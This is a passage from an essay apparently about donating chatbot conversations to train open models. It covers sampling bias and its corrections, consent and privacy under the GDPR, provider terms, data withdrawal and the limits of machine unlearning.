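The usual remedy is weighting, which counts some donors more than others so that the group matches the population on known traits. Suppose 890 of 1,000 donors are men, but half of all users are women. Each man then counts as 0.56 of a person and each woman as 4.5. If 60% of the men and 40% of the women want friendly letters, the raw result is 58% and the weighted result is 50%. The correction makes the result less precise, because 110 women now determine half of it. Under the usual formula, the 1,000 donors provide about as much information as 390 equally weighted ones. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) points out that this formula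 does not account for any selection bias that remains.

Some bias usually remains after weighting, because the method assumes that women who donate, for example, resemble women who don't. Weighting also requires enough donors in each group. In the part of the four-country corpus that Zaman and Hoque analysed, only one donor was 65 or older. Weighting by age would make that person's conversations represent those of every user that age in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan.

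How well weighting works depends on what researchers know about the people who are missing. Van Alten and colleagues used detailed census records to create weights that removed, on average, 87% of the volunteer bias in UK Biobank. But weighting can also leave large errors. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compared two surveys of vaccination in India with official records. The larger survey, with a median of 25,000 respondents, had an average error of 37% even after weighting. The smaller one, with 2,700 respondents, had an average error of 14%.

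In Chooi's election survey, matching people on demographic traits left the bias in place, but weights that included the actual election result removed it. Because those weights can't be calculated before an election, Chooi tried correcting the 2024 survey with the average $\rho$ from 2016, which cut the typical error in Trump's share of a state's vote from 13 points to 5. This worked because the bias was similar in both elections. A donation project could likewise measure $\rho$ in one round and use it in the next, as long as it recruited donors in the same way. But it would need a trustworthy outside measure at least once, and there is no equivalent of an election result for questions such as how stern a chatbot's letters should be.

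The economist James Heckman proposed a different correction in the 1970s, for cases where unmeasured traits affect both who takes part and the result. It starts with a model of each person's chance of donating, based on what is known about donors and non-donors alike. That model gives each donor a number, $\lambda$, which is large for people who seemed unlikely to donate. Someone with a predicted chance of 21% has a $\lambda$ of about 1.37, compared with 0.35 for someone with a chance of 80%. The unlikely donor probably had some unrecorded reason to take part, such as a wish to talk about a bad experience. The second step adds $\lambda$ to the model of the result:

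$$E[y \mid x, \text{donated}] = x\beta + c\,\lambda$$

Here $y$ is the result, such as well-being, $x$ is the person's known traits, and $\beta$ gives the effects of those traits in the whole population. If $c$ is zero, the unrecorded reasons for donating are unrelated to the result. Otherwise, the term $c\lambda$ corrects for their influence, if the method's assumptions hold.

To separate $\lambda$ from the known traits, researchers need a variable that affects whether people donate but not the result itself. A project could create one by offering randomly chosen people a larger payment. Zhang and colleagues used Heckman's method for their chat histories, but they predicted donation from length of use, gender, age and relationship status, all of which also appear in their model of well-being. Their correction therefore depends on hard-to-check assumptions about the shape of the statistical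 distributions. It also left out self-disclosure and heavy use, two of the strongest predictors of donation in their comparison.

Heckman's method needs information about people who refused to donate. Experiments can record it, as *Trust by Context, Not by Design* (2026) did in Switzerland by storing each participant's decision to donate or decline, but a public upload page normally collects data only from donors. Neither approach covers users who never heard of the scheme, unless a survey reaches them some other way, and neither can recover conversations that donors deleted before the upload.

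### Recruiting people instead

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by choosing participants themselves. For PRISM, published in 2024, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people living in 38 countries, including groups matched to the census in the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants talked to 21 language models and scored the replies from 1 to 100. They also described their background and what they wanted from a chatbot, so a developer can see whose preferences a model trained on the data would follow.

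Community Alignment, which Lily Hong Zhang, Smitha Milli and colleagues published in 2025, covers fewer countries but contains more judgements. About 3,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India made nearly 200,000 comparisons between replies. The researchers had first surveyed 15,000 people in these countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the replies of leading models did. If all the replies on offer express similar values, researchers can't learn which other values people would have preferred, even from a perfect sample. The team therefore had a model write deliberately different replies. Donated logs have the same problem, since the tenant could object to the stern letter but never saw any alternatives to it.

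These are still samples of volunteers. PRISM's participants had all signed up to Prolific, and matching them to the census corrects only for the traits that the researchers matched. A random sample of 1,500 would give far more accurate estimates than the million donors in the worked case, but PRISM's accuracy depends on its own $\rho$, which nobody knows. Its participants also talked to chatbots for a study, so they had less reason to bring up a broken boiler and a landlord they liked.

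Paid participants may also get a chatbot to answer for them, which would be a serious flaw in data meant to record human preferences. Sehgal and colleagues compared the times of 712,930 Prolific submissions with the ChatGPT histories of the 408 participants who made them. ChatGPT had helped with 1% of submissions, and more than half of those involved a subjective or personal answer, such as an attitude or a preference. Five percent of the participants made 64% of the assisted submissions. At this rate, the problem is small compared with the 8-point error in the worked case, though the researchers couldn't see the use of other chatbots.

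A sensible approach would be to collect real requests from donors, such as a tenant's request for a letter about a boiler, and put some of them to a recruited sample. The sample's votes would show how widely others share the donors' tastes, though they couldn't replace the tenant's own correction.

### When the bias matters

Selection bias does little harm when a project is looking for mistakes. If one donor shows that a chatbot gave the wrong deadline for challenging an eviction, the developer can check the law and fix the answer, whether or not the donor is a typical user. Bias does affect which mistakes are found, so if few tenants donate, wrong answers about tenancy may go uncorrected for years. The remedy is to look for donors with different problems, which doesn't require the right proportion of each group. This would also suit reward model training, since the reward models in Peng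 and colleagues' tests did better when their data came from more users.

Bias matters more when developers want to know how common a problem is. A complaint that appears in 10% of donated chats may appear in 2% of all chats, and a team that relies on the donated figure could spend its time on the wrong problem.

Who the donors are matters most when a model has to take a position on a question people disagree about, such as how bluntly to discuss death or how much to defer to parents, because there is no outside fact to check the donors' answers against. A model trained on the OpenAssistant rankings would learn mostly from young men who follow machine learning, and a developer has no good reason to favor their tastes over everyone else's. Bias on such questions is also hard to notice, because a model that reflects the donors' values will seem reasonable to the donors who test it.

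Personalisation, as in Jin and colleagues' experiments, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The model still needs examples from people with unusual tastes, and a default for new users it has no data on.

Developers also have to decide which population a model should represent. Chatbot users are an obvious choice, but a chatbot's answers affect other people too. For example, a landlord who has never used a chatbot may have to read a letter that a tenant wrote with one.

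## What counts as real consent?

Clicking "Accept" isn't always consent, so a project may have no right to use the conversations of people who clicked it. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets out the usual tests. Consent must be informed, specific and freely given, and people must be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it. It also requires a clear action, so a box that the company ticked in advance doesn't count. Companies can sometimes use personal data without consent on other legal grounds, but a donation project needs consent because donating means agreeing to give.

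The tenant's consent to donate the exchange about her boiler letter would be informed if she knew that strangers could read the exchange and train models on it. It would be specific if she had agreed to a stated purpose, such as training open models, and freely given if she could refuse without losing something she needed. It would be revocable if she could later withdraw the exchange, though this gets difficult once someone has trained a model on it. Her consent also doesn't cover her landlord, whom the letter may name.

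### Specific, broad and dynamic consent

Specific consent covers one stated use, and the project has to ask again before using the data for anything else. Broad consent covers a whole field, such as research on language models, under rules that the donor learns at the start. The GDPR allows this to some extent. Its preamble lets people consent to areas of research because scientists often can't state every purpose in advance. Dynamic consent, which Jane Kaye and colleagues described for biomedical research in 2015, lets donors choose the permitted uses and change them later.

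Donors learn the most about each use under specific consent, but a project with a new idea may have to contact thousands of people, many of whom won't reply. Broad consent avoids this by asking donors to trust whoever decides on later uses. Dynamic consent gives donors more say, but the project has to maintain the settings page and follow donors' choices for years. It also needs a way to recognise returning donors, which is awkward for a scheme like ShareLM that works without accounts.

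### WildChat's two notices

According to *WildChat* (2024), the paper that introduced the dataset, visitors had to consent twice before they could use the chatbot, first to an agreement on data collection, use and sharing, and then to a second message. Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) quote the second message in *AI Fiction in the Wild*: "By clicking OK, I agree that my data may be published or shared." This is plainer than most privacy policies, but the researchers wonder how many people read it or understood what it would mean for them.

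The conversations give some reason to doubt that users' consent was real. Gupta and colleagues found sexually explicit material in 10% of the English conversations in the first release. *Trust No Bot* (2024) reported deeply personal disclosures, and its researchers alerted WildChat's creators, who removed more sensitive details. Some users may have forgotten the notice, while others may have remembered it but felt safe because the site didn't ask for a name. A reminder beside the text box, like ShareLM's recording banner, would at least have helped those who forgot.

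Whether these users consented freely is also debatable, because they couldn't use the chatbot without agreeing to publication. During most of the period covered by the first release, OpenAI charged $20 a month for GPT-4 on its own site, so people who could pay had an alternative. Mireshghallah and Li argue that many WildChat users couldn't afford paid services or lived where providers blocked access. Gupta and colleagues consider this possible but point out that nobody knows who the users were. A project could avoid the problem by giving everyone the chatbot and asking separately for donated conversations, as Public AI plans to do, but it would then have to pay for the conversations of people who donate nothing.

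WildChat's creators redact data when users ask, according to *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026). But users first have to know that the dataset exists, and without an account they may find it hard to prove which conversations are theirs.

Paid studies have sought consent more carefully. Karnam and colleagues told InVivoGPT's donors about the risks before obtaining their explicit consent. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) told donors that it would study what AI systems can infer about users from their chat histories. This is a good example of specific consent because it told people about a use they might well object to.

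### What a thumbs-up agrees to

Suppose the tenant has opted out of training. After a long chat that moves from the boiler to her debts, she gives one of the letters a thumbs-up. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, the rating overrides her opt-out, so the company may train on the whole conversation, including the part about her debts, even though she was rating only the letter. Mireshghallah and Li add that choosing between two answers shown side by side can have the same effect.

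Rating a conversation can also override a choice that someone else made for the user. Anthropic doesn't train on business customers' chats by default, but it may train on a conversation that an employee rates. The customer can switch the rating buttons off. Anthropic also detaches the feedback from the user's and customer's identities before using it, and doesn't combine it with their other conversations. These measures limit the harm, but the employee may still not know that rating a conversation lets Anthropic train on it.

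OpenAI treats software developers more carefully. According to its *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*, feedback from its testing page for developers is off until an organisation's owner enables it. Clicking the thumbs-down on that page opens a form where the developer can choose to share the conversation. A donation project could use a similar form and let people send a rating without the text.

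The same page describes a more doubtful arrangement for companies that build products on OpenAI's models. A company can agree to share its product's traffic, and some that do so get free daily use of up to a million tokens (pieces of text) on the larger models and ten million on the smaller ones. The company has to confirm that it has the necessary permissions. If a housing charity shared its advice chatbot's traffic this way, the charity could get the free tokens, and a tenant using the chatbot would have to rely on the charity to ask her permission. Mireshghallah and Li point out that people in her position usually can't find out about such sharing, control it or benefit from it.

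### Share links that ended up in Google

Several incidents in 2025 showed that people can opt in to something without understanding it. When ChatGPT users created a link to a chat, they saw an unticked box labelled "Make this chat discoverable", with a line underneath explaining that ticking it allowed the chat to appear in web searches. Google still listed more than 4,500 shared chats, some of them highly personal (Nolan, 2025, *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot*). *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2026) later put the number at almost 100,000. OpenAI removed the option within days of the press coverage and called it a "short-lived experiment" (Morris, 2025, *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google*).

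Willison (2025), in *The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is to design privacy*, explains why a label that seems clear to programmers misled so many people. To understand it, users had to know that a link can be impossible to guess and still open to anyone who has it, that search engines keep an index of pages, and that ChatGPT could control whether a chat was included in that index. Many people also skip past any box that interrupts them. And since hardly anyone would want a private chat to appear in Google, some may have assumed that the label couldn't mean that.

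Users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, got no warning. Forbes counted more than 370,000 Grok chats in Google in August 2025, and the BBC's *Hundreds of thousands of Grok chats exposed in Google results* reported a search that found nearly 300,000. The chats included medical questions and at least one password. Two users whom Forbes contacted had no idea that their chats were public. Meta's chatbot app had a "Post to feed" button and explained that anyone could see the result. Willison considers that wording excellent, though he notes that Meta may have just changed it. People still posted humiliating conversations.

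In July 2026, shared Claude conversations turned up in Google too. Anthropic replied that outsiders can't guess its links, and that a search engine finds one only after someone posts it on a page the engine can access, according to Axios' *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search* (2026). That would not have protected the tenant if her sister had posted the link. Many of the chats stayed online after they disappeared from Google's results, so anyone who had saved a link could still open it.

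A ticked box is weak evidence that a donor understood the request. A project could ask each donor, "Who will be able to read your chat?" and accept the donation only if the answer is correct. This would lose some donors, but mostly ones who hadn't known what they were agreeing to.

### Do people know what their chats reveal?

People regard chatbot conversations as private. In a survey for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 82% of respondents rated them as sensitive or highly sensitive, but many had discussed their health, money or legal problems with ChatGPT. Respondents were unwilling to give a chatbot access to their emails or search history, even in return for features that normally cost $200 a month.

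People don't seem fully aware of what they have already typed. *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) was a small study in which participants used a chatbot with a panel that helped them deal with personal details in their messages. Seven said the study had made them think more about privacy or become more careful. One hadn't realised how much they had been giving away until they had to censor it.

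Misunderstandings about the technology also weaken consent. *Beyond PII* (2025) summarises earlier studies in which users thought that chatbots worked like search engines, didn't know that models can memorise text, and were wrong about what opting out and deleting would do. Someone who believes that deleting a chat removes it everywhere may donate more freely.

A project can't infer consent from people's general attitudes. In *PrivacySim*, Flemings and Annavaram (2026) had nine AI models predict how 1,000 people had answered questions about sharing data. The best model was right 40.4% of the time, and people's stated views on privacy were often not the most useful clue. The answers came from surveys, so actual behaviour may be even harder to predict.

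Longer explanations are unlikely to help much either. Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated in 2008 that reading every privacy policy a person encounters in a year would take about 76 working days. Designers have therefore tried to replace text with labels, settings and pictures.

### The Swiss experiment

*Trust by Context, Not by Design* tested a label and a set of controls on people who had just used a chatbot. In January and early February 2026, adults living in Switzerland asked the chatbot, which ran on Apertus, at least two questions about upcoming ballot initiatives. The researchers then showed each participant one of four randomly assigned versions of a request to donate their anonymised conversations to train an open-source model.

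The simplest version was a short text with a choice to donate or decline. Another version added a label, modelled on food nutrition labels, that covered who was behind the model, where its data came from, how it protected privacy and how it produced answers. A third version had a dashboard where people could choose how much data to share, for which purposes, where to store it and for how long. The last version had both the label and the dashboard.

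| Version of the request | Participants | Agreed to donate |
|---|---|---|
| Short text | 50 | 90.0% |
| Label | 53 | 90.6% |
| Dashboard | 45 | 93.3% |
| Label and dashboard | 57 | 93.0% |

Of the 205 participants, 188 (91.7%) agreed to donate. The researchers conclude that neither the label nor the dashboard affected the decision, and their Bayesian analysis favours no effect by about ten to one for the label and eight to one for the dashboard. This conclusion is somewhat too confident, because 90% agreed when shown the plain text, which left little room for an increase, and the 95% confidence interval for the dashboard runs from roughly halving the odds of donation to quadrupling them. The test of the label was weaker still, because people who saw it felt hardly better informed than people who didn't (4.83 compared with 4.67 on a six-point scale). A label that told them something new might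 have had more effect.

The dashboard did make people feel more in control, and they used it to set limits. Of the 102 people who had it, 67.6% allowed academic use only, 59.8% wanted their data deleted once it had served the research purpose, and 47.1% insisted on Swiss servers. Most were generous about the content, with 73.5% willing to share full conversations. (These figures include seven people who chose their settings and then declined to donate.)

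Since the researchers assigned the versions at random, people who saw only a yes-or-no question probably had similar limits in mind, but their "yes" didn't record them. These limits are a problem for open models. If a project published chats under a licence that lets anyone train on them, it would break the terms that two-thirds of the dashboard users chose. If it accepted only donors who allowed wider use, a donation rate above 90% could shrink to about a third. Some of the others might have agreed to an open licence if it had been the only option, but that would be a reason to distrust the yes-or-no question.

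Choosing settings may also make people think harder about the risks. On a six-point scale, perceived risk averaged 3.41 with the dashboard alone and 2.73 with the short text, although the researchers don't report a statistical test. If the difference is real, the dashboard improved consent without raising the number of donors.

Age and education predicted donation better than the design of the request did. Each step to an older age group roughly halved the odds of donating (odds ratio 0.52), which would lower a 91.7% chance of donating to 85%. Each higher level of education multiplied the odds by 1.53, which would raise the same 91.7% chance to 94%. Both estimates are rough because only 17 people declined, but they suggest that asking people to donate can skew the group of donors toward younger and better-educated people.

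The high donation rate may not carry over to an ordinary project. The donation was simulated, and the system never stored the conversations. Participants learned this only afterwards, so their choice was sincere, but the experiment can't show whether they would later have regretted it. About half of them came from LinkedIn, university networks and the researchers' personal contacts. This recruitment doesn't seem to explain the high rate, since people from a paid survey panel agreed just as often (92.9%). The setting probably mattered more, because it is hard to refuse a non-commercial project that promises to support Swiss democracy.

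The participants were also giving away very little. The survey took about eight minutes, and in 120 written explanations, one person in six said the data wasn't personal. Few people could say that about three years of chats, though it may be true of a couple of questions on a ballot. Even so, Swiss law treats questions that reveal political views as sensitive.

### How the request is framed

Donation rates varied much more in an experiment with real data. In *Me Among Us*, Chen and Pino (2026) asked 24 graduate students at an American design school to donate their anonymised school calendars, which can reveal friendships and daily routines. Before deciding, eight students explored charts of only their own patterns, eight explored charts of their own patterns next to other students' averages, and eight explored charts of only the whole group's combined data.

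Each group had eight students. Seven donated in the group that could compare themselves with others, five in the group that saw their own patterns, and three in the group that saw only the group's patterns. Differences at least this large would arise about 12% of the time if the framing had no effect, so the result is suggestive at best. Chen and Pino estimate that they would have needed about 54 participants to detect an effect of this size reliably.

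Students also rated their understanding of nine topics before and after seeing the charts. Their self-rated understanding of how much data the school would collect, and what kinds, rose by an average of 2.21 points on a seven-point scale. Their self-rated understanding of who had access fell slightly, perhaps because the charts made them think of new questions. The group that compared themselves with others reported the largest gains overall, so the most persuasive version may also have been the most informative. But nobody tested what the students knew, so they may have felt better informed than they were.

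Chen and Pino recognise that framing could also manipulate people into donating. They consider it acceptable only if it improves understanding, and regard an informed refusal as just as good an outcome as a donation. By that standard, a project shouldn't choose its consent page by counting donations. It could show people what is in their own archive, such as how many chats mention their health, and then check whether they understood who would receive the data.

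### Can anyone consent to unknown uses?

A donor can't know what people will do with her data in ten years, even if she understands everything a project tells her. The philosopher Vilhjálmur Árnason made this objection in 2004, in a debate about a national health database in Iceland. He argued that consent becomes less informed as it becomes more general, so agreeing to unspecified future research shouldn't count as informed consent.

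WildChat has already been used in ways its visitors probably didn't expect. Gupta and colleagues studied its erotica and fan fiction. To count users, they also grouped chats from different internet addresses that seemed to come from the same person. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* did the same. Neither team tried to identify the users, and the notice permitted publication. Training adds further uncertainty because anyone can adapt an open model for a purpose its developer never considered, so the tenant's letter could help train a model that landlords use to write eviction notices.

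In 2011, the philosopher Mark Sheehan replied to objections like Árnason's. He argued that a person can make an informed choice to let others decide, provided she understands that she is doing so. Someone who gives money to a charity without picking its projects has still made an informed decision if she knows how the charity picks them. Broad consent would then require good information about who controls the data and under what rules, rather than a list of every future study.

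Broad consent is easiest to defend when someone controls the data. In 2006 Mats Hansson and colleagues defended it for stored medical samples on three conditions: researchers handle the data safely, donors can withdraw, and an ethics board approves each new study. A public download can't guarantee ethics approval. Gupta and colleagues, for example, didn't seek approval from their university's ethics board, because WildChat was already public. This is common practice, but it means that broad consent to a public dataset lacks a safeguard its defenders relied on.

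A defender could answer that publication is itself a specific act. People who post recipes online know that strangers may use their recipes for anything, and the tenant can understand that anyone may read her boiler letter forever. This answer is good for one letter that she has just reread, but much weaker for a thousand chats that she barely remembers, especially since future programs may infer things from them that she can't see today, including her identity.

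Another option is dynamic consent, in which the project asks donors again when a new use comes up. *Trust by Context, Not by Design* cites an argument that this suits AI particularly well because developers may reuse the same data in several rounds of training. However, Kristin Solum Steinsbekk and colleagues argued in 2013 that broad consent with competent ethics review and regular updates for participants is more sustainable than repeated requests. Chat donors would probably ignore many such requests. The project could treat silence as agreement, but the new consent would then hardly be informed, and treating silence as refusal would shrink the dataset with each request.

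In 2016, Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm proposed meta consent, a compromise for health data in which people choose in advance how they want to be asked for consent. The tenant might give broad consent for her chats about cooking but ask to hear about each new use of chats about her health or her home. The project would have to sort her chats accurately, and it could honor her choices only for data it still controlled.

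An open-model project that keeps the logs private and takes responsibility for every use can reasonably ask for broad consent. If it wants to publish the logs, it should ask about individual conversations, soon after the donor has reread them, and tell her to assume that anyone may use them for anything.

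## What can a donor give away, and take back?

Suppose a woman's brother has bowel cancer. She asks ChatGPT how to support him through treatment, and pastes in her employer's internal leave policy to find out how much time she can take off. The reply opens with survival rates. She says she doesn't want statistics, only help asking her manager for leave, and the second reply gives her a good draft. A developer could learn from this chat, and she might gladly donate it. But it includes her brother's diagnosis, a document that belongs to her employer, and replies written by OpenAI's model.

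### Her brother and her employer

The GDPR gives health information special protection. Using it usually requires the explicit consent of the person it describes, so the woman can't consent for her brother. The law exempts purely personal and household activities, which probably include her asking for advice. But in 2003 the EU's highest court ruled that the exemption didn't cover a web page anyone could read. Bodil Lindqvist, a Swedish church volunteer, had written on her page that a colleague had injured her foot and was working half-time, which the court held was health data. The same objection applies to a public dataset that includes the brother's diagnosis if someone could work out who he is.

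Removing the brother from the chat would leave little of her request. A project could instead ask donors whether a chat describes anyone else and whether that person has agreed. She could easily ask her brother, but few people would ask a landlord or a former husband, and some would report consent without asking for it. The project could also keep such chats private and publish only a general lesson, for example that people who ask how to support a sick relative may not want survival rates.

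The employer probably owns the copyright in the leave policy, so the woman can't license it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues designed ShareLM to put an open licence on data that the user "creates and owns", which doesn't describe a document she pasted. Publishing a leave policy would do little harm, but a customer list may be a trade secret, and publication would end that protection. She could lose her job for donating a customer list, even if the project deleted the chat the next day. If she used a work account, her employer may control the whole log.

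The policy is also harder to leave out because she pasted it into the conversation instead of uploading it as a PDF. The ChatGPT archives that Karnam and colleagues collected store uploaded PDFs and images separately from the conversations. Donors had to share their conversations to take part, but they could withhold the files or be paid another $3 to include them. A project could detect long pasted passages and ask the donor where they came from.

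### The company's claim on the replies

The large providers restrict what people may do with their models' replies. Under OpenAI's consumer terms in force in 2025, users owned the replies but could not use them to develop models that compete with OpenAI. Anthropic's terms barred people from using Claude, or helping someone else use it, to build competing products or train AI models. Since May 2024, Google's terms have barred people from using AI-generated content from its services to develop machine learning models, even ones that don't compete with Google's.

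OpenAI's business terms made an exception for models that classify data, as long as the customer didn't distribute them. A reward model might qualify, but a project that wants to help open developers would have to publish it.

These terms bind the donor because she accepted them. But she isn't training a model, and giving away a reply she owns is quite different from building a competitor. Anthropic's clause about helping others looks riskier for donors, though it covers the use of Claude, not later use of old replies. The most likely penalty is that the provider closes the donor's account.

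A developer who downloads the dataset has made no agreement with OpenAI about the donor's chat, and a contract normally binds only the parties to it. To stop the developer, OpenAI would probably need a property right in the text. Copyright is a weak basis for that right, since the US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that copyright doesn't protect purely machine-written material. Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley argued in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that many restrictions in AI companies' terms may be unenforceable for this reason. However, most AI developers have accounts with these companies, and it is unclear how a court would treat one who had accepted OpenAI's terms and then trained on replies another user received.

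Chats with open models avoid most of this, but most people's chats are with closed models. The licence for Llama 3.1 lets developers train other models on its replies if they put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name, and models under the Apache 2.0 licence don't have that condition.

### Replacing the replies

Jin and colleagues avoided the problem by replacing ChatGPT's replies in WildChat with new ones from Llama. They call the result WildLlamaChat.

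If Llama answered the woman's first message without survival rates, her complaint about statistics would no longer make sense. A program that rewrites replies in response to complaints would still mark Llama's reply as the rejected one, and the resulting pair would teach the model a preference she never expressed. The problem is worst in long conversations because later messages often respond to earlier replies. By Jin and colleagues' count, 83% of user messages after the fifth turn in WildChat are new attempts at a request with feedback on the last answer. Feedback such as "shorten the second paragraph" is useless if the new reply has only one paragraph.

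Some complaints evidently still apply after the replies are replaced, because rewrites guided by the complaints did better with simulated users than unguided ones. Others, such as a reminder that the user had asked for French, would fit almost any reply. To measure what is lost by replacing the replies, someone would have to train one model on the originals and another on the replacements.

A project could reduce the loss by having a model check whether each complaint applies to the new reply, and dropping the pair if it doesn't. Or it could turn the complaint into an instruction, such as "no survival rates", and have an open model write one reply that follows it and one that doesn't. This keeps the woman's preference without any of ChatGPT's text, but the rejected reply would contain a deliberate mistake instead of one a chatbot really made. A project that mainly needs requests loses little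 by deleting the replies, because the requests are usable without them.

### How Europeans get their histories

A donor can only give what she can get out of her account. In the EU, her right to a copy of her data comes from Article 15 of the GDPR, the right of access. The first copy is free, and the company normally has a month to provide it. She doesn't have to explain why she wants it. In 2023 the EU's highest court confirmed this for a German dental patient who wanted his records because he suspected malpractice.

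Article 20, the right to data portability, covers less data but is better suited to donation. It applies to data that a person provided under a contract or with consent, and the company must supply that data in a format that other software can read. The person can also have the company send the data directly to another organisation, such as a donation project, where this is technically feasible. Her messages and ratings clearly count as data she provided. ChatGPT's replies may not, since EU regulators' guidelines exclude what a company infers or derives from a person's data.

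Using either right must not harm other people's rights. The same guidelines bar an organisation that receives data this way from using third parties' information for its own purposes, so it could not use the details of the brother's illness for those purposes even if the export is lawful.

Karnam and colleagues relied on Article 15 for InVivoGPT, but Americans could also donate because OpenAI offers the export in the United States. The legal right protects Europeans if a company removes the export button or leaves something out of the file.

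The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law proposed in November 2025, could weaken this safeguard. Under the Commission's wording, a company could charge for an access request or refuse it if the person abused the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". Donating chats to train a model is such a purpose, and so is gathering evidence. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes how six Uber drivers used access requests to find out how the company's systems matched, priced and rated their work. They won in a Dutch appeal court in 2023. According to a trade union study that Turki reports on, the amendment would make such cases harder.

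Donors would still have a good argument. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the exception would apply only if the request was "manifestly unfounded or excessive" and abusive, though the company would have to prove the abuse only to a "reasonable level". The proposal's preamble is more worrying because it also counts overly broad requests as excessive, and a donor's request for her whole history could be judged too broad.

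Europe's data protection authorities objected in February 2026. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, they wanted the test to be whether the person had an abusive intention, whatever the purpose of the request. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, moved in that direction. Under its *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from 22 June, a request is excessive if the company can demonstrate an abusive intention, such as when a person offers to drop the request in return for some benefit from the company. A donor wants nothing from OpenAI except her data, even if researchers pay her for it, so she would probably be safe under this version.

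None of this is law yet. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that the member states had agreed on their position. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* explains that negotiations with the European Parliament can begin only once Parliament has a position too. Turki reported on 17 November that Parliament was still discussing the package. A June draft from two of its committees largely preserves people's existing rights over their data, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). *Digital Omnibus*, by the Swedish employers' confederation Svenskt Näringsliv, attributes a pause in Parliament's talks to divisions within its largest group, the European People's Party.

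### Following a withdrawal

Suppose the woman donates the chat anyway, and six months later her brother finds out and asks her to take it back. Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier uses unlawful, but the project must generally delete the data unless it has another legal ground for keeping it or deletion would seriously impair the research.

The project first has to find the chat in its files. Donors can request removal through ShareLM's contact form, but they have to supply their random user number to prove that a chat is theirs. The extension has a button for copying the number, but someone who removed the extension months ago may no longer have it. People can also use the form to report other users' chats that break the rules against identifying details, so the brother could ask for removal himself if he knew where to find the form.

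Public copies are harder to deal with. Don-Yehiya and colleagues warn donors that once a version is out, someone has very likely saved it. The GDPR requires an organisation that published the data to take reasonable steps to tell others who are using it, but a project with an anonymous download page doesn't know who they are. Requiring users to register would help, as would a licence like the one for LMSYS-Chat-1M, under which users must delete their copies on request. A donor who used a Creative Commons licence, however, can't revoke it for people who already have the material. The brother's data protection rights would still apply, but enforcing them against thousands of strangers isn't realistic.

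Withdrawal also affects everything the project made from the chat. A labelling program may have scored the first reply as a 2, summarised what the woman wanted and written a better answer that mentions her brother's cancer. If the project builds user profiles, one may record that she dislikes statistics. Each of these records needs the original donor's number so that the project can find it later, and dynamic consent depends on the same record-keeping. The project would have to delete the labels and rewrites and rebuild the profile from her remaining chats. It can keep truly anonymous totals, such as the number of complaints about tone.

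The reward model and the chatbot are the last things made from a donor's data. The European Data Protection Board, made up of the EU's data protection authorities, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. It counts as anonymous only if the chance of getting people's data out of it is insignificant. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo app company Everalbum to delete face recognition models it had developed with users' photos.

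The Council of the EU's June draft is more lenient for some sensitive data. If removing the data from a model would mean re-engineering the model, the developer could instead prevent the data from being disclosed or used further. This exception covers only traces of data that the developer had tried to keep out, so a project that knowingly collected chats about illness could hardly rely on it.

### Can a model forget one chat?

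The sure way to remove a chat's influence is to retrain the model without it. Repeating the pre-training of a large model because one donor withdrew would be unreasonable, but donated chats usually enter in post-training, which takes much less compute. A project that keeps the pre-trained weights can start from them for each release and leave out the withdrawn chats. It has to retrain the reward model first, because training against the old one would pass the withdrawn chats' influence on to the new chatbot.

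In 2021, Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a way to make retraining cheaper. They split the data into parts, train a separate model on each part and combine the models' answers. If each donor's chats are all in one part, a withdrawal affects only one model. With 20 parts of equal size and $k$ donors who withdraw independently, the expected share of the work to repeat is

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{20}\right)^k$$

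One withdrawal requires repeating 5% of the original training, ten require about 40%, and twenty require about 64%, so the savings shrink quickly if the project lets withdrawals accumulate. The method suits reward models better than chatbots because reward models' scores are easy to average. However, each small model learns from only a twentieth of the data and may be less accurate.

Machine unlearning usually means something quicker, which is to adjust the finished model until it behaves as if it had never seen the data. A common method trains it to get worse at predicting the withdrawn text and to stay good at the rest:

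$$\min_\theta \; L_{\text{kept}}(\theta) - \lambda\, L_{\text{withdrawn}}(\theta)$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's weights, each $L$ is the penalty for predicting the corresponding text badly, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight training gives to removing the text. If $\lambda$ is too small, the model retains the text, and if it is too large, training damages the model's other abilities.

Tests of such methods have been discouraging. Weijia Shi and colleagues tried eight of them on models with 7 billion parameters for their 2024 benchmark, MUSE. Most at least partly stopped the models from reciting the text to be removed, but all except one left strong statistical signs that the text had been in the training data or that someone had tried to remove it. The methods also often made the models worse overall, and they worked poorly when removal requests came one after another, as withdrawals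 from a donation project would.

Forgotten material can also return. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues reported in 2024 that after unlearning with methods designed to preserve their other abilities, models still retained 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge on average. Compressing the models to four bits per weight, a routine step for running a model on a home computer, raised this to 83%. The same year, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger retrained unlearned models on some of the removed facts and tested them on other, independent ones. The models regained 88% of their original accuracy.

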